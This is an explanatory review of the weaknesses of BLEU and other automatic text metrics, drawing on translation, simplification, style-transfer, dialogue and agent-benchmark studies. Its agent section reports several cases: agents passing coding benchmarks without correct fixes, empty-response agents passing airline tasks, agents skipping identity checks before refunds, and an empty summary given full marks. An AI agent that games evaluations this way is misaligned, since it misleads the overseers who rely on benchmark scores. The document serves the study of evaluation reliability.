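| Space removed from a name | Acceptable | +0.50 |
| Wrong pronoun | Error | +0.06 |
| Chinese characters added after a name | Acceptable | −0.11 |
| Wrong title, such as "king" for "duke" | Error | −0.12 |
| Object missing | Error | −0.19 |
| Subject missing | Error | −0.21 |
| Sentences divided differently | Acceptable | −0.23 |
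| Ancient word given its modern sense | Error | −0.26 |
| Wrong word | Error | −0.27 |
| Wrong tense | Error | −0.29 |

The authors take a negative value to mean that the metric scored the damaged version higher than the original. They conclude that BLEU fails on missing subjects and objects and on wrong words. But standardising a set of differences normally means subtracting their mean as well as dividing by their standard deviation:

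$$z = \frac{d - \bar{d}}{s_d}$$

After that step, zero represents the metric's average fall, and a negative value means only that the score fell by less than average. BLEU's estimates fit this reading, averaging 0.002 when weighted by the number of pairs that both annotators accepted. The reading also explains why chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, has a large positive value for output in Chinese (+2.55) and negative values for all ten other edits. Output in Chinese shares almost nothing with an English reference, so its score probably falls enough to pull the average above the fall for every other edit. The negative values therefore probably don't mean that chrF scores those damaged translations higher than the originals.

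The order of BLEU's penalties in the table is a problem, even though the table can't show that BLEU rewards a missing subject. Writing a name such as "Zhong Yong" without the space lowered the score more than any other error except answering in the wrong language, because it merges two words that could each have matched into one that can't. A wrong word or a missing subject lowered the score significantly less than the average edit did.

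Centring also makes metrics harder to compare. The paper ranks MetricX-24, a neural metric from Google, as the most sensitive overall, but MetricX-24 deducted far less than its average for outputs in Chinese. That small deduction lowers its average and so raises its centred figures for all the other errors.

A simpler count in the same paper avoids the problem by recording only which version scored higher. BLEU ranked the original above a copy with its words shuffled in only 57.8% of cases, while every neural metric and language-model judge did so in at least 86%. In DEMETR, BLEU had passed the shuffling test every time. The references probably explain the difference. A modern translation shares few phrases with Legge, so BLEU has few matches to lose when the words are shuffled.

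### A rule that checks the logic directly

A metric can check only the words that express the logic instead of scoring the whole wording. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Logic-Consistency Text Generation from Semantic Parses*, on systems that turn database queries and other formal expressions into English. For a query that computes the average age of the dogs in a table, the system should write something like "What is the average age of dogs?" Writing "oldest" instead of "average" would change the question's meaning.

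Their check, BLEC, looks in the sentence for a counterpart to every number, operator and keyword in the query, then looks in the query for a counterpart to each key word in the sentence. An output fails if even one word has no counterpart, as with "oldest" here, and the score is the share of outputs that pass. BLEU would give the "oldest" question 0, but it would also give 0 to the correct question "What is the mean age of dogs?"

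To compare the metrics with human judgment, Shu and colleagues took 50 outputs from each of 15 rounds of training and had annotators mark whether each output was grammatical and consistent with its query. The correlations with the human results were:

| Metric | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (word overlap, designed for summaries) | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| BLEU | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| BLEURT | 0.02 | 0.94 |
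| BLEC | 0.66 | 0.007 |

Fifteen data points are too few to establish the second row's apparent link between higher BLEU scores and worse logic. If the points are independent, the 95% interval for BLEU's correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.31, which includes a modest positive relationship. BLEC's runs from about 0.22 to 0.88, so it probably does track the human judgments, though the interval is too wide to tell how closely. BLEC also had an advantage, because its designers built it to catch the kind of inconsistency that they asked the annotators to look for.

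BLEC needs a formal query to compare the text with. A request to summarize a letter or describe an X-ray doesn't include one, so a program would first have to extract the claims from ordinary prose.

### "No pneumothorax"

A metric for radiology reports needs to detect reversed meanings, because much of a chest X-ray report lists what the radiologist looked for and did not find. A single word can be the only difference between ruling out a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) and reporting one.

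Take a short reference report: "The heart size is normal. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) Two outputs each make one change to it:

| Change to the report | Clinical errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence becomes "There is a pneumothorax" | 1 | 89.2 |
| The last two sentences become "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion" | 0 | 51.9 |

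The first output could send a healthy patient for urgent treatment. The second has the same clinical content as the reference in fewer words, but scores 37 points lower.

The opposite mistake is worse for the patient but lowers the score by the same amount. If the reference reads "There is a pneumothorax" and the output reports none, the score is again 89.2. Suppose two patients in a hundred have a pneumothorax, the other 98 are normal, and a system writes the normal report above for all of them. If the references otherwise use the same wording, the system scores 99.8 over the whole set, even though it misses both cases and a radiologist would count two serious errors. Real reports vary far more in their wording, so no system would score that high, but the two missed cases would still account for very little of the lost score.

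A test set for medical text needs plenty of abnormal cases, and someone has to count missed and invented findings separately. An average score over a typical week's reports would mostly measure how well the system reproduces the phrasing of normal ones.

### Do current models make these errors?

Researchers planted nearly all of the errors in these studies. They insert "didn't" or swap in an antonym because such edits are easy to control, but translation systems may rarely make these errors. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that open models almost always preserve negation suggests that negation errors, at least, are now uncommon. A minimal pair shows how a metric would respond if an error occurred, but someone has to read real outputs to find out how often it does.

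The objection is weaker against pairs that start from a real mistake. For one part of their set, Amrhein and colleagues searched machine translations in four language pairs for badly mistranslated words and repaired them by hand. The machine's output became the wrong candidate, and the repaired version became the correct one. One translation about a feathered dinosaur had "crumbs like the Velociraptor" where the reference has "claws". Repairing it with "claws" raises the BLEU score, but the set also includes a repair with "talons", which BLEU scores exactly the same as "crumbs".

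The eight errors in the Classical Chinese study have a similar origin, although GPT-4o-mini and a set of rules produced the test pairs. The specialists had deliberately picked difficult passages and read translations of them by models such as Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2. Their list doesn't include a dropped "not", but it does include a duke translated as a king and an ancient word read in its modern sense. Either of these errors can leave a fluent English sentence that a reader who doesn't know Classical Chinese has no reason to doubt.

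## Why can an output that never does the task score well?

In the studies of altered meanings, most of the edited outputs had at least attempted the task, but a system can also skip it. BLEU does not take the instruction into account, so the score depends on how many word sequences the output shares with the references. That is how the advice to consult a doctor about strokes scored 53.3.

When a good answer resembles the input, repeating the input easily produces matches with the reference. Suppose the task is to explain what is wrong with the statement "A normal person has 4 arms", and the reference is "A normal person has two arms". An output that repeats the statement matches five of its six words, three of its five word pairs, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of 53.7. "People only have two arms" is correct but shares no three-word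 sequence with the reference, so it scores 0.

The score for copying is the BLEU score of the inputs against the references, so anyone with the test set can compute it before building a system. It is high when a good answer changes little of the input. By the formula for one wrong word, a 20-word sentence that needs one word changed in the middle scores 85.8 if the system copies it unchanged. A system that changes the right word but chooses a synonym of the reference's word also scores 85.8, and if it rewords anything else, it will usually score lower than the copy. BLEU was designed for translation, where this problem hardly arises because the input and the references are in different languages and copying normally scores very low.

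### The SemEval-2020 explanation task

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same language tasks. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes one about common sense. In its third part, systems received a statement that makes no sense, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge", and had to explain why. Crowd workers wrote three reference explanations for each of the 1,000 test statements. For the elephant, these were "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge", a sentence saying that a fridge is much smaller than an elephant, and one saying that most fridges aren't large enough. The organisers had told the workers not to just add "not" or "can't" to the statement.

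Seventeen teams took part. Besides computing BLEU, the organisers drew 100 test statements at random and had three crowd workers grade each team's explanation of each one, so every team's human score is an average of 300 grades. The graders used this scale:

| Grade | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ungrammatical, incomprehensible or unrelated to the statement |
| 1 | Only a negation or simple paraphrase of the statement, when a better explanation is obviously possible |
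| 2 | Relevant and appropriate, perhaps with a few errors or unnecessary parts; or a negation or paraphrase when a proper reason is hard to write |
| 3 | A solid explanation of why the statement makes no sense |

The team with the highest BLEU score, BUT-FIT from Brno, also tried a copy baseline, a dummy system that returns every statement unchanged. Jon, Fajcik and colleagues (2020), in *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, report that it scored 17.23, which would have put it fourth. Some of the results were:

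| System | BLEU | BLEU rank | Human grade | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUT-FIT | 22.4 | 1 | 1.84 | 4 (tied) |
| Solomon | 19.3 | 2 | 1.84 | 4 (tied) |
| KaLM | 18.5 | 3 | 2.08 | 2 |
| *Statement copied* | *17.2* | | *not graded* | |
| panaali | 17.2 | 4 | 1.22 | 11 |
| JUSTers | 16.1 | 5 | 1.94 | 3 |
| ANA | 15.7 | 8 | 2.10 | 1 |

Explanations written by people averaged 2.58. The copied statements explain nothing and assert what the system was supposed to refute. Yet they scored higher on BLEU than the systems that graders ranked first and third, so a developer who discarded every system below the copy baseline would have discarded the graders' first choice.

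Copying scores better on some statements than on others. "John put an elephant into the fridge" shares four of its seven words with the references, but only one two-word sequence, "an elephant", and nothing longer, so it would score 0 on its own. The 17.23 comes from pooling 1,000 statements, many of which must overlap more with their references.

The rank correlation between BLEU and the human grades, calculated from the published table with ties averaged, is 0.80 for all 17 systems (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). For the ten systems with the highest BLEU scores it is 0.28, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.4 to 0.8. The correlation is higher across all 17 because the six systems with the lowest BLEU scores also got the six lowest human grades, none above 1.05, while the other eleven all got at least 1.22. BLEU separated the systems that more or less worked from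 those that didn't, but was little help in showing which of the working ones was best. Jon and colleagues found the same pattern with Pearson correlation, which was 0.831 for all systems and 0.095 for the top five. The published scores give about 0.20 for the top five, but five systems are too few to settle much.

Jon and colleagues also graded 100 outputs from each of four of their own models. One model, first trained on translation, had mostly learned to copy the statement or negate it. For example, it returned the statement about four arms word for word. Its BLEU score was 16.8 and its human grade was 0.98, compared with 16.1 and 1.36 for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The team then took a model trained to pick the right explanation from three options and used it to choose among three systems' outputs. The average human grade rose from 1.62 to 1.70, while BLEU fell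 from 22.4 to 19.2.

The same team noticed that the human grades also have a weakness, since a negation and a paraphrase both get a 1. "The inverter is unable to power the continent" denies an absurd claim, while a paraphrase repeats it. The graders could see this difference in correctness but couldn't record it on the scale.

### Copying in other rewriting tasks

Sentiment transfer asks a system to turn a positive review negative, or a negative one positive, and keep everything else. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran, 2019) shows several systems' outputs for "i love this place, the service is always great!" The paper's own system changed "love" to "hate" and "great" to "terrible". An older system, StyleEmbedding, returned the review unchanged. If the first output were the reference, the unchanged review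 would get a BLEU score of 61.0.

*The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) compared published systems on 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, using human rewrites as references. A classifier judged whether each output had the requested sentiment.

| Output | BLEU | Outputs with the requested sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews left unchanged | 31.4 | 2.4% |
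| System with the highest BLEU | 22.5 | 84.3% |
| Language model with a classifier | 22.3 | 90.0% |
| StyleEmbedding | 15.4 | 9.5% |
| Delete/Retrieve | 12.6 | 90.9% |

Copying the input unchanged scored nine BLEU points higher than the best system. Pang thought this could mean either that no system had yet improved on copying or that BLEU alone is a poor measure of this task. The last column supports the second explanation, though Pang thought BLEU might still measure how much of the content survives.

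A system can score well on both sentiment accuracy and BLEU without doing the task. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) replaced each output that had the wrong sentiment with whichever right-sentiment output in the same batch overlapped most with the input. A complaint about coffee could therefore be replaced with praise for tacos from an unrelated review. Measured sentiment accuracy rose to 100%, BLEU against the inputs stayed within its usual variation, and BLEU against the human rewrites went up.

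Splitting long sentences is another case where the best-scoring output is the original. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, had four people split sentences into shorter ones wherever they could do so without harming the grammar or meaning. They scored the first 70 sentences against a standard set of references:

| Text | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, eight references | Grammar (1–5) | Meaning kept (1–5) |
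|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 59.85 | 94.63 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Split by people | 43.90 | 73.03 | 4.43 | 4.70 |

Adding references raised the copy's BLEU score more than it raised the score of the human splits, widening the copy's lead from 16 points to almost 22. The eight references used simpler vocabulary but contained no split sentences, so together they included nearly every word sequence in the original.

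Sulem and colleagues then compared BLEU with human ratings of simplicity for 12 sets of outputs, including the originals and the human splits. The rank correlation was −0.60 with one reference and −0.42 with eight, so simpler text tended to score lower. With references that did split sentences, the correlation among six systems built for splitting was still −0.70, although six is a small sample and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). A later project on sentence splitting, *MinWikiSplit* (2019), dropped BLEU because of these findings and had people rate 300 sentences instead.

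Copying does not always win, as Mao and Lee (2019) found when they tried it on three collections used for paraphrasing, in *Polly Want a Cracker*:

| Collection | BLEU for copying | Best published system |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 65.26 | 45.74 |
| Quora questions | 41.59 | 43.54 |
| MSCOCO image captions | 19.0 | 44.0 |

Different people wrote the captions for each picture, so the captions share fewer words. The comparison isn't exact for Twitter and Quora, because earlier papers hadn't published their test samples and Mao and Lee used the whole collections. Copying got similar or higher scores on repeated random samples.

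Although the systems in all these comparisons are long out of date, the copy scores still apply because they depend only on the test set. A 2026 model evaluated on the same Yelp references would be measured against the same copy score of 31.4.

A copy baseline is trivial to compute and should accompany any BLEU score for a rewriting task. On the Twitter data, Mao and Lee could cut 42% of the text from the start of each post, and the remaining copied text still outscored the best published system. But even a score above the baseline may come from either real paraphrasing or copying with a few edits that happen to match the references, so someone has to read the outputs to find out which.

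### Metrics that also use the input

Some metrics compare the output with the input as well as the references. The simplest subtracts one BLEU score from another. *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021) uses this version, called iBLEU:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha \cdot \text{BLEU}(\text{output, references}) - (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{BLEU}(\text{output, input})$$

Whether copying still scores best depends on the weight α. A copy has a BLEU score of 100 against the input, so with α = 0.9 copying on the Twitter data gets 0.9 × 65.26 − 10 = 48.7. The best published system could get at most 41.2, even if its outputs had no overlap with the inputs. With α = 0.8 copying gets 32.2 and the system's maximum is 36.6, so the system could win, but only by changing most of the wording. For simplification with eight references, Sulem and colleagues report the same system-level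 correlations for iBLEU as for BLEU, so the subtraction made no difference to the ranking results.

SARI, which Xu and colleagues proposed for simplification in 2016, gives separate credit for the words an output adds, keeps and deletes, and averages the three. Take the input "The physician commenced treatment" and the reference "The doctor started treatment". The figures below count single words only, whereas the full metric also uses longer sequences:

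| Output | Added | Kept | Deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician commenced treatment | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 22 |
| The doctor began treatment | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 83 |
| The doctor stopped treatment | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 83 |

SARI gives an unchanged copy of the input credit only for keeping words, so it prevents copies from scoring well, as it was designed to. But "began" and "stopped" are both added words that the reference doesn't contain, so the reversed sentence gets the same score as the correct one. The scores are still equal when longer word sequences are included.

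In the study by Sulem and colleagues, SARI correlated positively with simplicity, at 0.52 for the seven sets of outputs without splitting and 0.26 for all 12, though neither correlation was statistically significant. SARI rewards changes, including some harmful ones, and its correlation with preserved meaning was −0.72.

Unchanged input can score well on GLEU, a metric from grammar correction that also takes the input into account. Sudhakar and colleagues recommended GLEU for sentiment transfer and wrote that it avoids the weaknesses of other automatic metrics, but their own results don't support that claim. On Amazon reviews, the unchanged input scored 19.3 and the best system scored 14.9. On Yelp reviews and image captions, the unchanged input came second.

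### Did the customer get the train?

In some tasks, a program can check whether the user got what they asked for. The oldest example is dialogue systems that book trains and restaurants, which researchers also long evaluated with BLEU. In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) tested a baseline that picks a random training sentence of the right type, such as one stating a restaurant's price range, and ignores special values such as "yes", "no" and "don't care". The baseline could therefore turn a no into a yes, yet it scored 80.7 on one restaurant data set, compared with 87.0 for the best trained model.

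MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations with a tourist information desk in Cambridge, made completion part of the standard evaluation. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, explain its three measures:

- The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last venue or train offered meets the user's requirements, for each thing the user wanted.
- The success rate is the share in which the system also gave every detail requested, such as a phone number.
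- BLEU against the human operator's replies stands for fluency.

Papers often combine BLEU with the inform and success rates in a single score. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) gives this score as BLEU + 0.5 × (inform + success). One extra BLEU point offsets a two-point fall in the success rate. A system could leave more customers without the details they asked for and still improve its combined score by phrasing its replies more like the operator's.

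The success rate also measures task completion only indirectly. Nekvinda and Dušek note that the evaluation replaces names, numbers and addresses with placeholders before scoring. A reply containing the placeholder for a phone number counts as giving the number, whether or not the real system would have filled in the right one. The system also answers turns from a recorded conversation, so it has to name the venue at the same turn as the human operator did. When *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) let one system converse with a simulated user instead, its success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%.

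Dialogue systems succeed less often with real users than with simulated ones. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) reports one system that succeeded in 40.4% of conversations with simulated users but only 14% with people, although the system that did best with the simulator also did best with people. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) describes a 2019 competition in which the best system with simulated users had a success rate of 88.8%, while a different system came first with people, at 68.3%.

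Current evaluations of customer service agents check what the agent did. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records for an airline, a shop or a phone company. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which uses this benchmark, counts a conversation as a success when the final database and the required communications match the task's specification. This check doesn't compare the agent's wording with a reference text, though BLEU remains common elsewhere in dialogue research.

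*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) in effect ran a minimal-pair test on τ-bench, the benchmark's 2024 predecessor. When it replayed a passing conversation but corrupted the meaning of one database change, the score dropped from 1 to 0.

### Running the code

Code allows the same kind of check, because a program can run it. Suppose the reference is a Python function whose body is `return age >= 18`, meant to identify adults:

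| Body of the function | Works? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `return age > 18` | No, it rejects 18-year-olds | 78.3 |
| `return not age < 18` | Yes | 60.8 |

The scores include the function's first line, `def is_adult(age):`, and count each name, number and symbol as a word. The first version fails a test that calls the function with the age 18, and the second version passes it.

Tests also catch output that only copies the input. If the task is to fix one wrong symbol in the middle of a 400-symbol file, returning the file unchanged scores 99.4 on BLEU by the formula for one wrong word, but fails a test written for that bug. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, grades fixes with such tests, according to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026).

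A passing result is only as reliable as the tests. If the tests cover only the ages 10 and 40, both versions of the function pass. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which agents passed without a correct fix on 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose tests people had vetted. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on another coding benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without completing any of its tasks.

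### When doing nothing passes

Checking the outcome has an equivalent of the copy baseline, which is an agent that does nothing. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is then an unchanged database, which a do-nothing agent also produces. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The loophole affects fewer retail tasks, 5 of 115 according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Developers do repair such benchmarks, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions a release of *τ²-Bench* with more than 75 corrected airline and retail tasks. Running a do-nothing agent first is still as sensible as computing a copy baseline.

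An agent can also reach the right final state by the wrong procedure, for example by issuing a valid refund without checking who is asking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites research by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found such violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes. Some evaluations therefore score the steps as well. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a measure that compares the agent's actions with a list of expected ones.

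Other checks only appear to inspect the outcome. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records, and some of its tasks ask the agent to add something to a record. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that the benchmark reports success to the agent without changing the record, and grades the message the agent sent. Searching a reply for the right answer is also risky, and Zhu and colleagues warn about words like "not" in their proposed checklist. A program that searches for "eligible for a refund" would accept "You are not eligible for a refund".

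When the task is to write a summary, explanation or letter, there is no database to compare or code to run, and an automatic check may not even require any text. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that opened the chapter it was supposed to summarize, read it and stopped. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring program gave it full marks.

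## What does a BLEU score still tell you?

Most of the faulty outputs discussed so far scored higher than they deserved. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. An output may score badly because it reverses a fact or ignores the instruction, but a correct answer worded differently from the reference may score no better.

In a 2022 competition on writing feedback for learners of English, each system received a sentence from a student's essay with a preposition error marked in it, and had to write a comment explaining the error. *Sentence-level Feedback Generation for English Language Learners* (Behzad, Zeldes and Schneider, 2022) compares the BLEU scores of its best system's comments on 215 test sentences with human evaluators' verdicts. About 49 comments (23%) were correct but had a BLEU score below 50. The overall human score implies that about 130 comments were correct, so more than a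 third of the correct comments scored below 50.

Scores above 60 mostly matched the human verdicts. But 41 of the comments were identical to their references, and all 41 appeared word for word in the training data, so some of that agreement came from comments the system had memorised.

Behzad and colleagues also examined half of the comments that the evaluators had marked incorrect. In about 14% of these, the system suggested the right correction but said the original wording was not wrong. When a student wrote about working "on a factory", for example, the comment began "It is not incorrect" and then recommended "in". Another student wrote "Parents worry about they waste time", and the system correctly explained that "worry" takes a that-clause here, without a preposition. If only words are counted, neither comment shares a four-word sequence with its reference, so both get a BLEU score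 of 0 without smoothing.

A difference in layout can also produce a BLEU score of 0. Klöser, Beele and colleagues (2024), in *German Text Simplification*, trained language models to rewrite German web texts in simpler language. They translate one example into English. In the reference, people with aphasia "have difficulties to find words", followed by "Or difficulties to speak words. Or difficulties to understand words." In the model's version, they have problems, followed by three bullet points: "to find words", "to speak words" and "to understand words". The two texts have the same content, but no four-token sequence matches, so BLEU is 0.

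The English version scores 0 because the model didn't end each bullet point with a full stop. If it had, "to find words." and the other two items would each have matched as a four-token sequence, and the score would have been 32.2. Klöser and colleagues blame the bullet points, but the English version still scores 0 without them.

BLEU still separated a weak model from a much better one in this study. A version of GPT-2 scored 8.2, and a newer model with 7 billion parameters scored 26.0. Human readers rated how well the two models kept the content of other texts, and gave them 1.34 and 2.68 out of 3. But a 13-billion-parameter version of the newer model scored 25.8, slightly below the smaller version, although it does better on other tasks. Each text had only one reference, and the references came from a dozen websites with different styles, so a model could lose points for writing in a different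 style from the reference.

### Fifteen years of comparisons with human judgment

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collects 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human evaluations from 34 papers to find out how far the two agree in general. Reiter borrowed the method from medicine, where reviewers use fixed search terms and criteria so that they can't just pick the studies they know. In June 2017 he searched paper titles in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. He kept correlations that used standard BLEU and covered at least five systems or, for scores of single texts, at least five texts.

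The standard for a good correlation also came from medicine. Researchers sometimes judge an AIDS drug by how much it lowers the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. That is safe only if earlier studies have shown that the two go together. BLEU is a similar substitute for finding out whether people can use a text. Reiter adapted thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments, and called a correlation high from 0.85, medium from 0.70 and low below that. The results were:

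| What BLEU scored | Machine translation | Other text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole systems | Mostly medium or high | Poor |
| Single texts | Poor | Poor |

Much of the difference between the rows arises because averaging evens out chance differences in wording. The columns probably differ because the writer has more freedom in one task than in the other. A source sentence determines most of what a translation must say, while two good reports on the same data may include different facts.

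Even for whole translation systems, the correlations varied widely. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs annual competitions, and Reiter compared ten years of results for news translation between German and English. These are some of them:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
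| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The organisers changed the correlation formula in 2014, but that can't explain the earlier swings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) suggests that the low correlations up to 2012 may come from strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores, as Systran did in the comparison by Callison-Burch and his co-authors. Whatever the cause, a correlation that changes this much on one task is a poor guide to the next.

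Reiter found only one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people could perform a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the 34 papers he reviewed measured the effect on real users. He concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems discard bad ideas quickly. The evidence does not support using it for other kinds of generated text, for single outputs, or as the main evidence in a paper that one method beats another.

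### Outliers and small differences

One or two very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, because almost any metric will give them low scores. The two human translators in the 2002 study had a similar effect at the other end of the scale. Mathur and colleagues measured how much this matters in the 2019 WMT results, where people had rated translations from 0 to 100. They identified outliers by each system's distance from the median:

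$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \cdot \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|)}$$

Here $s$ is a system's average human score, and they removed any system with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. They used medians because a single extreme system shifts the mean and the standard deviation but hardly moves a median. BLEU's correlations with the human scores changed as follows:

| Translation direction | Systems before and after | All systems | Outliers removed |
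|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to German | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Chinese to English | 15, 13 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Gujarati to English | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The last row shows why both figures are needed. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati system too high, so removing that system improves the correlation by hiding their mistake.

Correlations are even less reliable for a few similar systems. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, which included three of the same systems, the correlation was −1. Mathur and colleagues attribute such swings partly to noise from the small number of systems. The weak correlation among the best SemEval systems is therefore not good evidence that BLEU gets worse as systems improve.

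Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so the same study also compared 1,362 pairs of systems:

| Difference in BLEU | What the human ratings showed |
|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | One system significantly better in half of the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half |
| 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter |

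Most papers at the time reported BLEU gains of one or two points. According to Mathur and colleagues, when the score rose by that much, people judged the output to be better only about half the time.

Some of these disagreements may be due to having too few human ratings. Each system typically had 1,500 to 2,500, which may not be enough to detect a small improvement, so some of BLEU's apparent false alarms could be real gains. Too few ratings can't explain the top row, where the human ratings showed a clear difference and the BLEU scores did not.

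Checking a second metric helps less than one might expect, because metrics often make the same errors. BLEU shared 80% of its errors with TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics in the comparison, including two that use neural language models.

### The strongest case for BLEU

Most of this evidence comes from old translation systems. The best recent argument for BLEU comes from chatbots, where the earlier studies suggest it should do poorly. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' replies and vote for the better one. The researchers had other models write reference answers to 889 prompts, then checked how often the user's preferred reply also had the higher BLEU score, compared with the 50% expected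 from guessing.

| How the winner was chosen | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to score replies. The paper gives 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section. The second figure looks more likely because the first would put the larger model below the smaller one, though larger reward models don't always do better. BLEU is only slightly below either figure. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU's nine-point lead over picking the longer reply is very unlikely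 to be due to chance.

Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, did worse than choosing the longer reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the replies, compared with 1.6 times for Claude. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the references got longer relative to the replies, with a correlation of −0.78.

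Chang and colleagues think the extra unmatched text obscures the useful matches. The brevity penalty is probably another reason. When the reference is 4.5 times as long as a reply, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.03. Making the reply 20% longer raises this factor to 0.06, doubling the score if the precisions stay the same. When the reference is only 1.6 times as long, the same change raises the score by 31%. Very long references therefore make BLEU behave more like a measure of reply length.

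Agreement rose as the researchers added references, up to five. But they added the references in a fixed order, starting with Gemini's and DeepSeek's and adding Claude's fourth, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of references from that of their quality. Five references improved agreement by about two points at most over a single good one.

BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning in a larger set of 18,219 conversations. The paper suggests this is because equivalent expressions can look different. BLEU can also give a wrong answer a high score. A 100-word solution that matches its reference except for one wrong number in the middle scores 97.4.

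### Training a model with BLEU

The same researchers then used BLEU to train language models. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, BLEU scored them against a reference, and training made the above-average answers more likely. They used the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, on which the model initially had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows average results on four instruction-following tests, with GPT-4.1-mini grading the answers. The last column is for models trained to reproduce the references directly, for the same number of steps.

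| Model | Before | BLEU as reward | Reward model | Direct training on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

Training with random rewards raised the result for Qwen2.5-7B by only one point and lowered it for Qwen2.5-3B by more than four, so the BLEU scores gave the models useful information. But training directly on the references worked about as well for two of the models and clearly better for the third. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning from good answers, whether or not BLEU is used to compare outputs with them.

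A smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts supports this. Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained with the data set's original references, nearly half of them written by people, and 42.4 with references from Claude. With references from Gemini it reached only 34.6, hardly better than before training. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the training setup limited answers to 512, so their length was probably part of the problem. Training with five references per prompt didn't help here either, and that model reached 44.2.

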